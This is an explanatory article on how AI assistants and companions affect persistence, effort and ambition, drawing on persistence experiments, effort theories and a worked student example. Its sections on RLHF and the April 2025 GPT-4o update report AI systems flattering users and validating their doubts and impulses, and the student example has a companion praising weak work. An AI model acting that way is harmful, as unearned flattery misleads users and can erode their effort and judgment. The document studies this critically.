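# How AI Companions and Assistants Affect Motivation, Effort and Ambition

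## The question and the terms it needs

AI assistants are programs, such as ChatGPT, that answer questions and carry out tasks in conversation. AI companions are programs that people talk to for company, encouragement or emotional support. The same program often serves as both. Psychologists, computer scientists and education researchers are studying how using these programs affects motivation, meaning whether people keep going when work gets hard, how much work they do, and what they set out to achieve. Most of the concern is that people will lose motivation. Someone who can get any homework finished in seconds, and who hears that most of their ideas are good, may have less reason to try. These programs could also increase motivation if they help people when they would otherwise give up.

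Hanna, an invented student, is in the first year of a public health degree and finds the statistics course hard. She pastes the weekly problems into an assistant and gets back complete solutions with every step written out. In the evenings she opens a companion app. She pastes in three rough paragraphs of an application for a summer research post and reads in reply that they are exceptional. She has not yet sent the application, but she then role-plays the interview in the chat, and the scene ends with a job offer and congratulations.

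Hanna has received a *ready answer*, a complete solution that leaves her nothing to work out. She has also received *unearned praise*, which is stronger than her contribution warrants, and had a *simulated success*, the experience of achieving something in a conversation, role-play or game without achieving it in life. None of these is harmful by definition. A worked solution can teach, kind words can get a nervous applicant to send an application, and a rehearsal may make the real interview go better.

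### The parts of motivation

*Persistence* is continuing with a task after it becomes difficult. If Hanna gives up on a hard exam problem after thirty seconds, her persistence on that problem is low, whatever marks she got in the weeks before. *Effort* is the mental or physical work a person puts into a task, regardless of the result. Hanna's homework marks rise when she uses the assistant, even though she puts in less effort, so the marks are a poor guide to how hard she is trying.

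*Ambition* is the difficulty and reach of the goals a person sets and means to pursue. The definition includes the intention to pursue them because Hanna may come away from the pretend interview talking about a research career and still do nothing about it. *Intrinsic motivation* is wanting to do a task because it is interesting or enjoyable. *Self-efficacy* is a person's belief that they can succeed at a particular task. *Self-regulation* is steering one's own behaviour towards a goal, including deciding when to ask for help. A student who makes herself try each problem for ten minutes before opening the assistant is regulating herself well.

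These can all change in different directions within a single week. Praise could raise Hanna's self-efficacy for writing applications while ready answers lower her persistence in statistics. Her intrinsic motivation might rise as her effort falls, because she enjoys the course more without the dull algebra. Or she might discover in the exam that she cannot do the problems alone, and lower her ambitions to match. A headline that AI "reduces motivation" is hard to interpret without knowing which of these the researchers measured, and on what task.

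### Effort saved and effort lost

Reducing effort is often beneficial. Psychologists use the term *cognitive offloading* for a physical action, such as writing a note or typing into a calculator, that reduces the mental demands of a task. An accountant who adds up columns by machine gets less practice at adding, but she doesn't want that practice. Hanna does lose something if she hopes to read a clinical trial report by herself one day, because working the problems was how she would have learned to. A classmate who needs one number for a poster and never plans to use statistics again would lose nothing by using the same solutions. Skipping work saves a person effort, but they lose something if the work itself would have given them something they want, such as a skill or an accurate idea of what they can do.

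The line is hard to draw in practice. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested people on sums with fractions, which any calculator can handle. They answer the objection that such sums are safe to hand over by arguing that learners who never master fractions cannot go on to algebra. That is convincing for children, but less obviously so for the participants, who were Americans in paid online studies and had presumably finished with school mathematics. For adults, the more serious loss would be a general habit of stopping when the answer does not come at once, which could spread to work that nobody else can do for them. A single short session cannot show whether such a habit forms.

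People may also misjudge which kind of effort they are giving up. The finished homework arrives tonight and the exam is in two months.

### Why replies tend to please at once

Assistants may give complete and flattering replies partly because of how developers train them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company takes a model already trained on a large body of text and trains it further on examples of good replies. Its engineers then have the model write replies to a prompt, score them, and adjust the model so that higher-scoring replies become more likely. The score combines several signals, including whether the reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

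To capture what people prefer, developers often show raters two replies to the same prompt and ask which is better. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the consequences mathematically (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for this training). In the most common version each reply gets a number, its reward *r*, and developers fit these numbers so that the chance of a rater preferring reply A to reply B equals

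1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

Training then multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(β*r*) and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. β is how hard the developers push towards high reward. Suppose raters choose a flattering reply over a frank one 60 times in 100. The gap in reward is then the natural logarithm of 60/40, about 0.41. If the model originally gave the two replies equally often, it will give the flattering one 60% of the time when β is 1, which matches the raters' preference, and 88% of the time when β is 5, which exaggerates it.

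The paper mainly studies agreement with a user's false belief, but its theorem covers any feature of a reply that tends to go with high reward. Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps in favour of such agreement were common in their experiments. The same arithmetic would favour complete solutions over hints if raters like them better, which seems likely, though the paper did not test it.

Researchers use *sycophancy* to mean an AI system's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter its user more than the case warrants. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes sycophancy about facts, about a person's reasoning and about their feelings. It also cites studies in which flattery from a computer pleased people who could tell it was insincere, so people can rate a flattering system highly without being fooled by it.

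In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and encouraged their doubts and impulses. The update had added a training signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI judged that this and other changes had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. Some of its expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but the users who tried the new version liked it, and OpenAI went ahead. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Although it is unclear how much the buttons contributed, since several changes were made together, the episode shows that users can approve of a system that its makers decide a few days later is bad for them.

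### How many people use assistants and companions

OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). About half of American adults now use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026). Pew's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026) puts daily use at 24% of adults.

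Estimates of how many people use AI for companionship vary with the wording of the question. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) found that 4% of American adults say they use chatbots for companionship, 10% for emotional support or advice, and 42% to search for information. Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) asked more broadly about social, emotional and personal uses, and 27% of adults who use the internet reported them. Some of that use bears directly on ambition, as 39% of these users had turned to AI over decisions about career or education, according to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026).

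Younger people report more use of AI for companionship. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% of whom had used AI as a companion. Schoolwork is a more common use, at least among American teenagers. *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (Silberling, 2026) reports a Pew survey in which 54% had used chatbots for help with schoolwork and 12% for emotional support or advice. Frequent use doesn't necessarily mean strong enjoyment. *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (Youth AI Safety Institute, 2026) reports a survey of 9- to 17-year-olds in which 47% of teenagers used AI at least weekly in their free time, but only 11% of teenage users enjoyed it "a lot".

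### How researchers measure motivation

Researchers cannot observe motivation directly, so they infer it from what people do or ask them about it. One behavioural measure is the skip rate, the share of problems that a person passes over without entering an answer. Liu and colleagues told participants that wrong answers carried no penalty and that their pay did not depend on their score. A person who could not solve a problem could therefore still guess, so skipping meant declining to try. With a flat fee, though, skipping was also the quickest way to finish and get paid. This incentive was the same with and without AI, so it does not by itself explain a difference between the groups, but it means that the skip rate partly measures how much care people take over an online task when extra care earns them nothing.

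Time on task is another option, but it is ambiguous, since someone who spends forty minutes on a problem may be thinking or looking at a phone. To measure intrinsic motivation, researchers often end the required part of a session, let people choose between more of the same task and other activities, and record who carries on. For self-efficacy and ambition, they mostly use questionnaires, though people may misremember or give the answer that sounds best. Researchers can sometimes check self-reports against records of behaviour. When Liu and colleagues asked people how they had used the assistant, 37 reported not using it at all, and according to the chat logs, 84% of those had never sent it a message.

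To find out how a period of AI use affects people afterwards, researchers need an *unaided test*, a task done without AI after a period of work with it. Scores earned with the assistant open mostly reflect the assistant. In the first experiment by Liu and colleagues, one group solved twelve fraction problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, then lost it without warning and faced three more problems alone. A comparison group did all fifteen without AI. Unaided performance matters more for a student who will sit an exam, or for anyone who must judge whether the AI's answer is right, than for someone who uses AI only to save effort and will nearly always have it.

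The study is a *randomised experiment* because chance decided who got the assistant. Keen and reluctant people should therefore be spread about equally across both groups, so a later difference points to the AI as its cause. This reasoning applies only to the comparison between people with and without the assistant. In the second experiment, 61% of those with the assistant used it mainly to get answers and 27% for hints or clarification, and those who took answers went on to skip more problems. But they had chosen to ask for answers, so they may have been less patient to begin with, even though the groups had done about equally well on three easy problems at the start.

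Researchers usually state the size of a difference as an *effect size*. The most common one, Cohen's *d*, is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. By convention, a *d* of about 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. In the first experiment, people who had worked with AI skipped an average of 20% of the unaided problems, and the others skipped 11%. The standard deviation was about 33 percentage points, so *d* is 9/33, or 0.27. With such a wide spread and only three problems, most people in both groups must have skipped nothing, and the difference comes from a larger minority in the AI group who gave up on problems. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, ran from 0.04 to 0.51, or from almost no effect to a medium one.

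Even that range may overstate the effect. The researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people with an assistant could reach three by copying. In all, the study lost 43 of the 163 people working alone and only 6 of the 191 with AI, so the AI group probably kept the kind of weaker participants that the other group had lost. When the researchers repeated the experiment and screened people before the assistant appeared, the skip rates were 10% and 7%, with a *d* of 0.10 and an interval from −0.07 to 0.26. That interval includes zero, so the second result is compatible with no effect on skipping, although the people who had used AI still solved fewer problems.

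### Strong and indirect evidence

An ideal study would assign AI use at random, record what people do as well as what they report, test them without AI, and follow them for months. Few studies come close to this. Liu and colleagues ran sessions of about 15 minutes and tested people immediately afterwards, so their study gives good evidence about a short-term effect but none about whether it lasts or builds up.

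Surveys can cover years of ordinary use, but they seldom show what caused what. In the Gallup survey, the young people who used AI as a friend were also lonelier. Gault notes that Gallup's researchers warned they could not tell whether loneliness had led to the AI use or followed from it. Any finding that heavy users of AI put less into their studies has the same problem, since students who have lost interest have the most reason to have AI do the work.

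Much of what people believe about AI and motivation comes from older psychology experiments on praise, rewards and daydreams of success that didn't involve AI. Some of this work is strong evidence about people, but it is indirect evidence about the effects of chatbots, because the setting may change the effect. For example, a child who hears "well done" from a strict teacher learns something about her work that she may not learn from a program that praises nearly everything.

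## How people decide whether effort is worth it

Many times in an evening, Hanna decides whether to work on a problem, paste it into the assistant or leave it blank. Four theories of such choices, from psychology and economics, give different reasons why AI might change how hard people try. AI could alter what people expect to gain from effort, how long they think a task should take, how close they believe they are to a goal, or how hard it is to resist an easier option. The theories largely agree that ready answers reduce effort while the assistant is open, but they differ on the effects of praise and on what happens once the assistant is gone.

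### Weighing cost against reward

The simplest theory treats effort as a price. *Beta and theta oscillations track effort and previous reward*, a study of brain activity in people who were accepting or declining offers of work, uses this formula:

SV = R − k × E²

The subjective value of an offer is SV = R − *k*E², where R is the reward, E is the effort, and *k* is how much the person minds effort. If R is 10 and *k* is 1, a task is worth nearly 10 when it takes almost no effort, 6 when the effort is 2, and 1 when the effort is 3.

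Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013), in *The expected value of control*, developed a fuller theory for mental effort. It concerns cognitive control, which people need when they pursue a goal against distraction or habit. For example, naming the ink colour of the word GREEN printed in red takes control, because reading the word is automatic. In the theory, the brain chooses both which task to control and how intensely, and it compares the options by their expected value:

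EVC(signal, state) = Σ [Pr(outcome | signal, state) × Value(outcome)] − Cost(signal)

The signal is a particular task pursued at a particular intensity, and the state is the person's situation, including the difficulty of the task. For each possible outcome, the brain multiplies its probability by its value. It adds these up and subtracts the cost of the effort, which rises with intensity. The value of an outcome also includes what it makes possible later:

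Value(outcome) = immediate reward + γ × (highest EVC available afterwards)

γ is a number between 0 and 1 for how much the future counts. The brain then picks the signal with the highest EVC. Shenhav and colleagues argue that a region called the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex does this calculation, but the theory of effort could be right even if they have the wrong region.

Suppose Hanna values a solved problem at 10. Working on it herself gives her a 70% chance of solving it and takes effort she rates at 4, so the expected value is 7 − 4 = 3. Pasting it into the assistant gives a 95% chance and takes effort she rates at 0.5, so the expected value is 9.5 − 0.5 = 9. But working also gives her practice that will be worth 10 in the exam. If γ, the weight she gives that later benefit, is 0.9, working is worth 3 + 9 = 12 and she does the problem herself. If γ is 0.5, working is worth 3 + 5 =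 8 and she pastes. She may know that practice would help her and still take the ready answer, because the exam is far off.

Now suppose the assistant is gone and the exam is over, so that only the immediate reward counts. Working is still worth 3 and skipping is worth 0, so she should work, however many answers she pasted before. Pasting matters only if it changed one of the quantities in the formula. If lack of practice has cut her chance of success to 35%, working is worth 3.5 − 4 = −0.5, and she skips. She gives up because she has lost skill, though she is as willing to work as before. Liu and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, that people who always have help may misjudge their chances because they don't find out what they can do alone.

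What matters for effort is how much *more* likely success becomes if she tries harder. *Computational Link Between Motivational Factors and Cognitive Deficits in Depression* (2026) expresses this in a version of the theory that includes people's beliefs about control:

U(f) = V_c × P(f) + V_e × (1 − P(f)) − η × f

Here *f* is effort, P(f) is the believed chance of a correct response at that effort, V_c and V_e are the values of being right and wrong, and η is the value subtracted for each unit of effort. More effort is worthwhile as long as each added unit raises P(f) enough to outweigh η. Unearned praise could therefore reduce effort or increase it. If Hanna comes to believe that her application will succeed as it stands, P(f) is already high and further work adds little. But if the praise convinces her that her revisions make a real difference, P(f) rises more steeply with effort, which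 gives her a reason to keep revising.

### Evidence that people weigh costs and rewards

Li, Vriens and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation to exert effort dynamically adapts to reward context and environmental controllability*, tested 61 students in the Netherlands. On each trial, a student could accept a sum, such as 4 + 1 + 1 or 4 + 7 + 9, for 40 or 50 points, or decline it and do a trivial sum for 30. In some blocks of trials, a correct answer to an accepted sum earned the points 80% of the time, and in others 20%. Students accepted more often when the sum was easier and the reward larger, but the size of the reward did not affect their accuracy. The odds of accepting (the chance of accepting divided by the chance of declining) were about 2.2 times as high in the blocks where correct answers were usually rewarded. The stakes were low, as the points only improved a student's chance of winning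 a five-euro voucher.

People will also pay to avoid mental effort. *Why is cognitive effort experienced as costly?* (2025), a review by Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau, describes experiments in which participants gave up money, and even accepted physical pain, to avoid the hardest versions of a memory task. The task was to say whether each letter matched the one a set number of places earlier. Researchers don't agree on why people avoid mental effort. One proposal is that it uses mental resources they could apply to something else. If so, an assistant might make Hanna more reluctant to work by hand, because she could be getting on with other things while it produces the answer. Otto and colleagues consider the proposal too loosely defined to give firm predictions.

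There is evidence that people try hardest when success matters and a task is difficult but still possible. If so, an assistant could increase effort by making a hopeless problem manageable. For example, a hint that raises someone's chance of success from almost nothing to 50% gives them a new reason to work.

People weighing whether effort is worth it can misjudge how much time and effort a task will take. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people predicted that simple tasks would take about 43 seconds with AI, but they took 86. The easiest versions took 70 seconds with AI and 60 without it. People accurately predicted the effort of working with AI but overestimated the effort of working without it, predicting 2.66 on a rating scale when the actual average was 2.36. These errors would lead them to use AI more often than accurate estimates would justify. However, *Cognitive offloading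 and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) found that AI reduced reported mental effort on every task, by an average of 0.61 points on a 7-point scale, even though it sped up only a few. Someone who cares more about saving effort than time might reasonably use AI even when it is slower.

### When effort is not just a cost

Most of these theories assume that effort is unpleasant. *The Unpleasantness of Thinking* (David, Vassena and Bijleveld, 2024) combined 170 studies and found that tasks people rated as more mentally demanding were also more frustrating, with a strong association of 0.85. It concluded that mental effort is inherently aversive. *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?* (Grund, Roelle and Schmid) calls that conclusion premature. The correlation between tasks could have other explanations. For example, people fail more often at demanding tasks, and failure is frustrating.

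People can also find the same outcome more rewarding when they have worked for it, according to evidence reviewed in *The Effort Paradox* (Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola, 2018). If so, a ready answer saves Hanna effort but also takes away some of the satisfaction of finishing. *Effort paradox redux* (2025) considers whether people really value effort in itself. They may instead be crediting effort with the pleasure of its results, or seeking it only because it has led to rewards before, as in the theory of learned industriousness. Valuing effort may also protect people from doing too little. Across several studies, *More Effort, Less Fatigue* found that people were slightly more willing to exert effort on things that interested them, and felt less tired afterwards. Researchers can account for all this by adding a term for enjoyment to a cost-benefit formula, but if they add terms after seeing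 the results, the formula can fit almost anything.

People may not recalculate whether effort is worth it before every task, which fits the theory less well. *The Cost of Regulating Effort* (Kukkonen, Braem and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments in which cues announced the reward and difficulty of either the next trial or the next six. People used the cues only when they applied to six trials. Adjusting effort may itself take effort, so people settle on a level and keep to it for a while. This could explain why someone who has just had an hour of easy answers from an assistant starts the next problem half-heartedly, even if she knows the assistant is gone. The effect should wear off once she has had time to adjust.

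### A shifting sense of how long work should take

People may also judge a task against what they are used to. Liu and colleagues suggest that when AI regularly finishes tasks in seconds, people come to expect tasks to be short, so working alone feels harder than before. They compare this to hedonic adaptation, in which people get used to better or worse circumstances and judge new events against them. They offer this account as a possible explanation for their results, but they did not measure expectations.

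They give no formula, but a common one for a running average captures the idea:

r(t+1) = r(t) + a × (x − r(t))

The reference point *r* is how long the person feels a task should take, and *x* is how long the latest task took. After each task, *r* moves a fraction *a* of the way towards *x*, so it never moves if *a* is 0 and becomes equal to *x* if *a* is 1. A task that takes *T* seconds then feels *T* − *r* seconds too long.

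Suppose, using invented numbers, that Hanna at first expects a problem to take 60 seconds, and *a* is 0.3. The assistant then gives her five answers, each in 5 seconds. Her reference point falls to 43.5 seconds after the first answer, then to about 32, 24, 18 and 14. A problem that takes her 90 seconds by hand would have felt 30 seconds too long before and now feels 76 seconds too long, although neither the problem nor her ability to solve it has changed.

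The formula also predicts that if she works through three 90-second problems without help, her reference point will recover, rising to about 37, 53 and then 64 seconds, slightly above where it began. Liu and colleagues argue that each answer from the assistant makes working alone feel worse and the next answer more tempting. This cycle continues only while she keeps asking for answers or giving up after a few seconds. Taking the assistant away might therefore restore some people's patience within minutes, while others might stay impatient because they skip the long problems that would reset their expectations.

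The argument depends on whether people have one reference point or several. Someone who drives to the shops every day does not expect to walk there in the same time. If Hanna has separate expectations for problems she solves with the assistant and problems she solves without it, quick answers may not make her own work feel slow.

The evidence for shifting reference points comes mostly from settings without AI. Otto and colleagues cite studies in which context biased people's ratings of effort and their choices. *Worth the work?*, a study of how monkeys trade effort for reward, concluded that how heavily they weigh effort adapts, and it cites earlier animal research in which the order of experiences changed such trades. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, a reward's effect depended on what else was on offer. When average rewards were low, the odds of accepting an offer were 2.5 times as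 high for 50 points as for 40. When average rewards were about a third higher, the odds were only 1.7 times as high. But this is a reference point for rewards, not for time or effort, and higher average rewards did not significantly reduce the students' overall willingness to work.

*Beta and theta oscillations track effort and previous reward* found that people were much less likely to accept an offer that required more effort, but the effort in earlier offers made no detectable difference. If reference points moved quickly, an easy offer should have made the next hard one less acceptable.

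Reference points might instead move slowly. If *a* were 0.02, Hanna's five quick answers would lower her reference point only from 60 to about 55 seconds, which would hardly affect her that evening. Two hundred such answers over a term would lower it to about 6 seconds. Researchers could then miss an effect that matters in daily life if they ran only a short laboratory session. They could test this by asking people how long a problem should take before and after weeks of using an assistant.

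### The gap between a goal and perceived progress

The psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier compared people pursuing goals to a thermostat, which heats a room only while it is colder than the setting. In its simplest form, the idea is that people work in proportion to the distance they think they have left:

effort = k × (g − p)

In the formula, *g* is the goal, *p* is the progress a person believes they have made, and *k* is how strongly they respond to the gap. When *p* reaches *g*, effort stops. Suppose Hanna wants her application to be worth 80 out of 100 and thinks her draft is worth 50, so the gap is 30. After the companion calls it exceptional, she thinks it is worth 75. The gap is now 5, and the formula predicts a sixth as much effort, although the draft hasn't changed. A pretend interview that ends in a job offer could have a similar effect if she feels that she has partly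 reached her goal.

In Carver and Scheier's theory, people who are progressing faster than they expected feel good and ease off, which they called *coasting*. This can be sensible, because it frees time for other goals. If Hanna's application were nearly finished, it would make sense for her to go back to statistics. Unearned praise is a problem because it makes her coast too early.

Jeffrey Vancouver, a psychologist at Ohio University, applied this reasoning to self-efficacy. People confident of succeeding may decide they need less preparation. *When self-efficacy negatively relates to motivation and performance in a learning context* (Vancouver and Kendall, 2006) reported that higher self-efficacy went with lower motivation and worse performance. A later experiment by Vancouver, Gullekson and colleagues found that self-efficacy lowered motivation and the quality of work on each task, but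 people took on more tasks. They apparently spread their effort more widely, so whether motivation appears to fall or rise depends on whether a study measures one task or counts how many tasks people take on.

Albert Bandura, who developed the concept of self-efficacy, held nearly the opposite view. In *Negative self-efficacy and goal effects revisited*, Bandura and Locke (2003) argued that people create gaps as well as close them, by setting themselves harder goals, and that people who believe in their abilities set harder ones. They cite nine meta-analyses, each combining many studies, which they take to show that self-efficacy improves motivation and performance. On this view, Hanna might respond to praise by deciding to apply for a more competitive post, and work harder as a result.

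Both effects fit in the same formula if confidence, *s*, can raise the goal and perceived progress together:

effort = k × [(g + b × s) − (p + c × s)]

*b* is how much confidence raises the goal, and *c* is how much it raises perceived progress. More confidence increases effort when *b* is larger than *c* and reduces it when *c* is larger. If praise raises Hanna's goal by 10 points and her opinion of the draft by 25, she will do less, but if those numbers are swapped, she will do more. Praise for her potential seems more likely to raise the goal, and praise for the finished paragraphs to raise perceived progress, although this is a guess about how people would interpret the praise.

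### What the self-efficacy dispute settles

Part of the disagreement comes from how studies make their comparisons. People with higher self-efficacy tend to perform better than people with lower self-efficacy, but studies that follow the same person over time usually find no relationship or a weakly negative one. Able people have good reason to be confident and also do well, so comparing people with each other can make confidence look more helpful than it is. This cannot explain the whole disagreement, though, because the experiment by Vancouver, Gullekson and colleagues compared people with each other and still found a negative effect.

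The two sides also disagreed about the quality of the evidence. Bandura listed 20 methodological faults in research that had found negative effects. Vancouver replied on an Ohio University web page that 15 of the criticisms were false or mostly false and the other five were true but trivial.

Later work has tried to explain how both patterns could occur. *Computational Model of Self-Efficacy's Various Effects on Performance* starts with a model of goal choice in which self-efficacy has a positive effect, then adds processes that can produce negative effects or none. *Demand-perception and self-motivation as opponent processes* (Bledow, 2013) proposes that people alternate between noticing how much a task demands and motivating themselves to do it. *Cognitive control* (2025), a review of research on mental health, adds that a large reward may fail to motivate people who doubt they can do what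 is needed to earn it.

Confidence seems to help people take on a task, but it may also reduce how hard they work at it afterwards. Encouragement could lead someone to apply who otherwise never would. It could also hurt someone who has already decided to apply, by making them less likely to write another draft. The evidence that confidence reduces effort is narrower than the evidence for its benefits.

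### The cost of resisting an easy option

*Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) shows mathematically that an extra option can hurt people if ignoring it takes self-control. Economists usually assume otherwise, because people can ignore options they don't want. Fudenberg and Levine model a junior researcher who can hand work to an AI system, but they argue that the model applies to any skill that people learn by doing slow and frustrating tasks.

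In each period the researcher chooses one of two projects. A short-term project pays 1 immediately if it succeeds. A long-term project pays nothing now and a larger amount, Γ, in the next period. A skilled researcher always succeeds. An unskilled one succeeds with probability p_N when working alone and with a higher probability, p_A, when using AI. After working alone, the unskilled researcher can become skilled in the next period. After using AI, they stay unskilled. The payoff from a period is:

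u = r_now − α × (τ − r_now)² + δ × r_next

r_now and r_next are the expected payoffs in this period and the next, and δ is how much the researcher values the future. τ is the largest expected payoff they could have had immediately. The middle term is the cost of resisting temptation, which depends on how far the chosen option falls short of τ and on α, the severity of the self-control problem. Because AI makes quick success more likely, it raises τ from p_N to p_A for an unskilled researcher, even one who doesn't use it.

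An example with invented numbers shows the consequences. Let p_N be 0.5, p_A be 0.8 and α be 1.5, and let a successful long-term project be worth 2 after discounting (δ × Γ = 2). The payoffs for an unskilled researcher are then:

| Choice | No AI available | AI available |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term project, alone | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Long-term project, alone | 0.63 | 0.04 |
| Short-term project, with AI | – | 0.80 |
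| Long-term project, with AI | – | 0.64 |

Without AI, the researcher prefers the long-term project. Once AI is available, the short-term project becomes the better way to work without it, because the long-term project requires them to resist a larger immediate payoff. Suppose δ is 0.9, so the current period counts for a tenth of their long-run average payoff. They still decline to use AI, because they want to become skilled and can then earn 1 in every period. But they now begin with the short-term project, and their long-run average falls from 0.96 to 0.94. The availability of AI has made them slightly worse off and less ambitious, even though they never use it. Fudenberg and Levine call this *reversal*.

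This result depends on the square in the formula. If the effort of resisting temptation rose in a straight line, AI would make both ways of working alone less attractive by the same amount, and their ranking would not change. With the square, AI reduces the appeal of the long-term project more, because that project was already further from the tempting payoff. Fudenberg and Levine base the assumption on earlier research suggesting that each additional bit of self-control is harder than the last.

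A less patient researcher uses the AI. If δ is 0.5 and the long-term project is still worth 2, the short-term project with AI becomes the best choice, and the researcher gives up both the long-term project and the skill, which is called *discouragement*. With a milder self-control problem, such as an α of 0.5, the same researcher keeps the long-term project but has AI do it, which Fudenberg and Levine call *blowing off*. Hanna's statistics homework looks more like blowing off, because she still hands in the whole assignment and wants the degree but isn't learning the statistics.

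### When temptation leads people to learn

The model can also produce *encouragement*, in which AI leads someone to acquire a skill they would otherwise have avoided. Being skilled has a drawback, because a skilled researcher can always have a quick success and must resist that temptation in order to work on a longer project. For example, suppose p_N is still 0.5 and p_A is still 0.8, but α and the discounted long-term payoff are both 5. Without AI, an unskilled researcher gets 1.25 per period from long-term projects and a skilled one gets 1, so the researcher stays unskilled. When AI is available, having to resist the temptation to use it reduces the value of staying unskilled to at most 0.8, so a patient researcher becomes skilled to get away from that temptation.

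The researcher's average payoff falls from 1.25 to about 0.91 if δ is 0.9. In this example, the researcher also becomes less ambitious once skilled, switching from long-term to short-term projects.

Fudenberg and Levine cite earlier research on self-control problems with social media, and experiments in which people let AI reason for them even when this hurt their performance. They offer no new data. The evidence they cite makes temptation plausible but does not show that an unused assistant changes which projects people choose. An experiment could test that by giving a random half of participants access to an assistant and comparing the difficulty of the tasks the two groups choose.

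Some of the assumptions are also restrictive. The researcher either does a project alone or hands it to the AI with minimal input, and so cannot ask for a hint or learn from the AI. Fudenberg and Levine also assume that skilled people do better without AI than with it, which is doubtful wherever AI matches or exceeds experts. They acknowledge that if AI helped skilled people too, it could strengthen the incentive to become skilled. In a more general version of the model, they show that even a patient person may keep using AI if skills fade quickly.

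### Predictions for AI use

Taking the assistant away would help distinguish between these theories. In Fudenberg and Levine's model, the temptation disappears with it, so people who haven't lost any skill should be as willing to work as before. If people's reference points have shifted, they should be less patient for a while even if they are just as skilled. Experiments on persistence after AI use are relevant here if they separate the effects of lost skill from those of lost patience.

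Most of the predictions about praise and simulated success in the table below are inferences from the formulas, because none of these theorists was writing about companions that flatter their users or act out successes with them. The predictions also don't account for the difference between liking and wanting, which could matter if people keep seeking praise they no longer enjoy much.

| Theory | Ready answers | Praise | Simulated success |
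|---|---|---|---|
| Cost against reward | Less effort while AI is available. Afterwards, less only if skill, expected success or a settled level of effort has fallen | More effort if people conclude that work pays off, less if they think success is already assured | More effort if rehearsal improves their chances, less if the pretend success replaces part of the reward |
| Shifting reference point | Less persistence afterwards, recovering as people work unaided | Less effort if they get used to praise for little work | Less persistence if real success comes to seem slow |
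| Gap between goal and progress | Less effort once the task seems finished | Less effort on the praised task, possibly more on others | Less effort if people feel closer to the real goal |
| Self-efficacy (Bandura) | Less effort if people come to doubt what they can do alone | More effort and harder goals if people believe the praise | More effort if people come away believing they can succeed |
| Temptation (Fudenberg and Levine) | Usually less learning, sometimes more. Can affect choices even if unused. Willingness returns when AI is gone | Less long-term work if quick praise is a tempting reward | Less long-term work if pretend success is a tempting reward |
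| **Where predictions conflict** | **After AI is gone:** a shifted reference point lowers persistence even if skill is intact, while the temptation model predicts no loss | **Direction of the effect:** Bandura's theory predicts more effort on the praised task, the gap theory less | **Direction of the effect:** more effort if it builds confidence, less if it feels like progress |

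## Persistence after an AI that gives answers is taken away

People who lose an AI assistant partway through a set of problems might give up sooner than they used to, because quick answers have made them impatient, or their old willingness to work might return at once. Liu and colleagues tested this in three randomised experiments with 1,222 participants in total. In each experiment, people who had used AI solved fewer problems after losing it than people who had worked alone. They also skipped more problems, but in the largest experiment the difference in skipping could easily have been due to chance.

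The study has since passed peer review, and the researchers presented it at the Conference on Language Modeling in October 2026, according to Live Science's *10 minutes is all it takes for AI assistance to erode your motivation* (2026).

### The three experiments

The participants were Americans recruited through Prolific, a paid-study website, who received a fixed $2.60 or $3.40 for about 15 minutes. The AI groups had GPT-5 in a sidebar next to each problem. For the fraction problems, the researchers had given GPT-5 the solutions in advance, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Then the sidebar disappeared, and everyone faced three more problems alone, which they could skip without penalty. The instructions had said that ChatGPT would be unavailable for some problems, but not which ones, so its removal was abrupt but not a complete surprise.

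In the first experiment, participants had the assistant for twelve fraction problems, which progressed from single steps such as 5/6 − 1/3 to three-step calculations. In the second, participants solved three easy problems alone before getting the assistant for eleven more. In the third, participants answered one reading comprehension question alone, five with the assistant and then three without it. Each question presented two short texts and usually asked how the writer of one would respond to the other. The researchers counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, because nobody could read the texts that quickly.

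The table shows results for the last three problems, when nobody had AI.

| Experiment | People recruited | Solved: AI group | Solved: no AI | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 354 | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, with a pretest | 667 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading | 201 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The differences in problems solved were statistically significant in all three experiments. The differences in skipping were significant in the first and third experiments but not in the second (P = 0.239). If AI made no difference to skipping, a gap at least as large as the second experiment's would still appear in about 24 of 100 such experiments. The second experiment's result matters because it was the largest of the three and fixed the main fault of the first, which had excluded far more weak participants from the group working alone.

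The third experiment found a larger effect on skipping (*d* = 0.42), but it was based on few skips. Each group had about 85 people, who were each given three problems, so the percentages work out to roughly 20 skips in the AI group and two or three in the other. As a check, the researchers left out the two lowest scorers in the AI group. This lowered the group's skip rate from 8% to 6%, but the difference between the groups was still significant.

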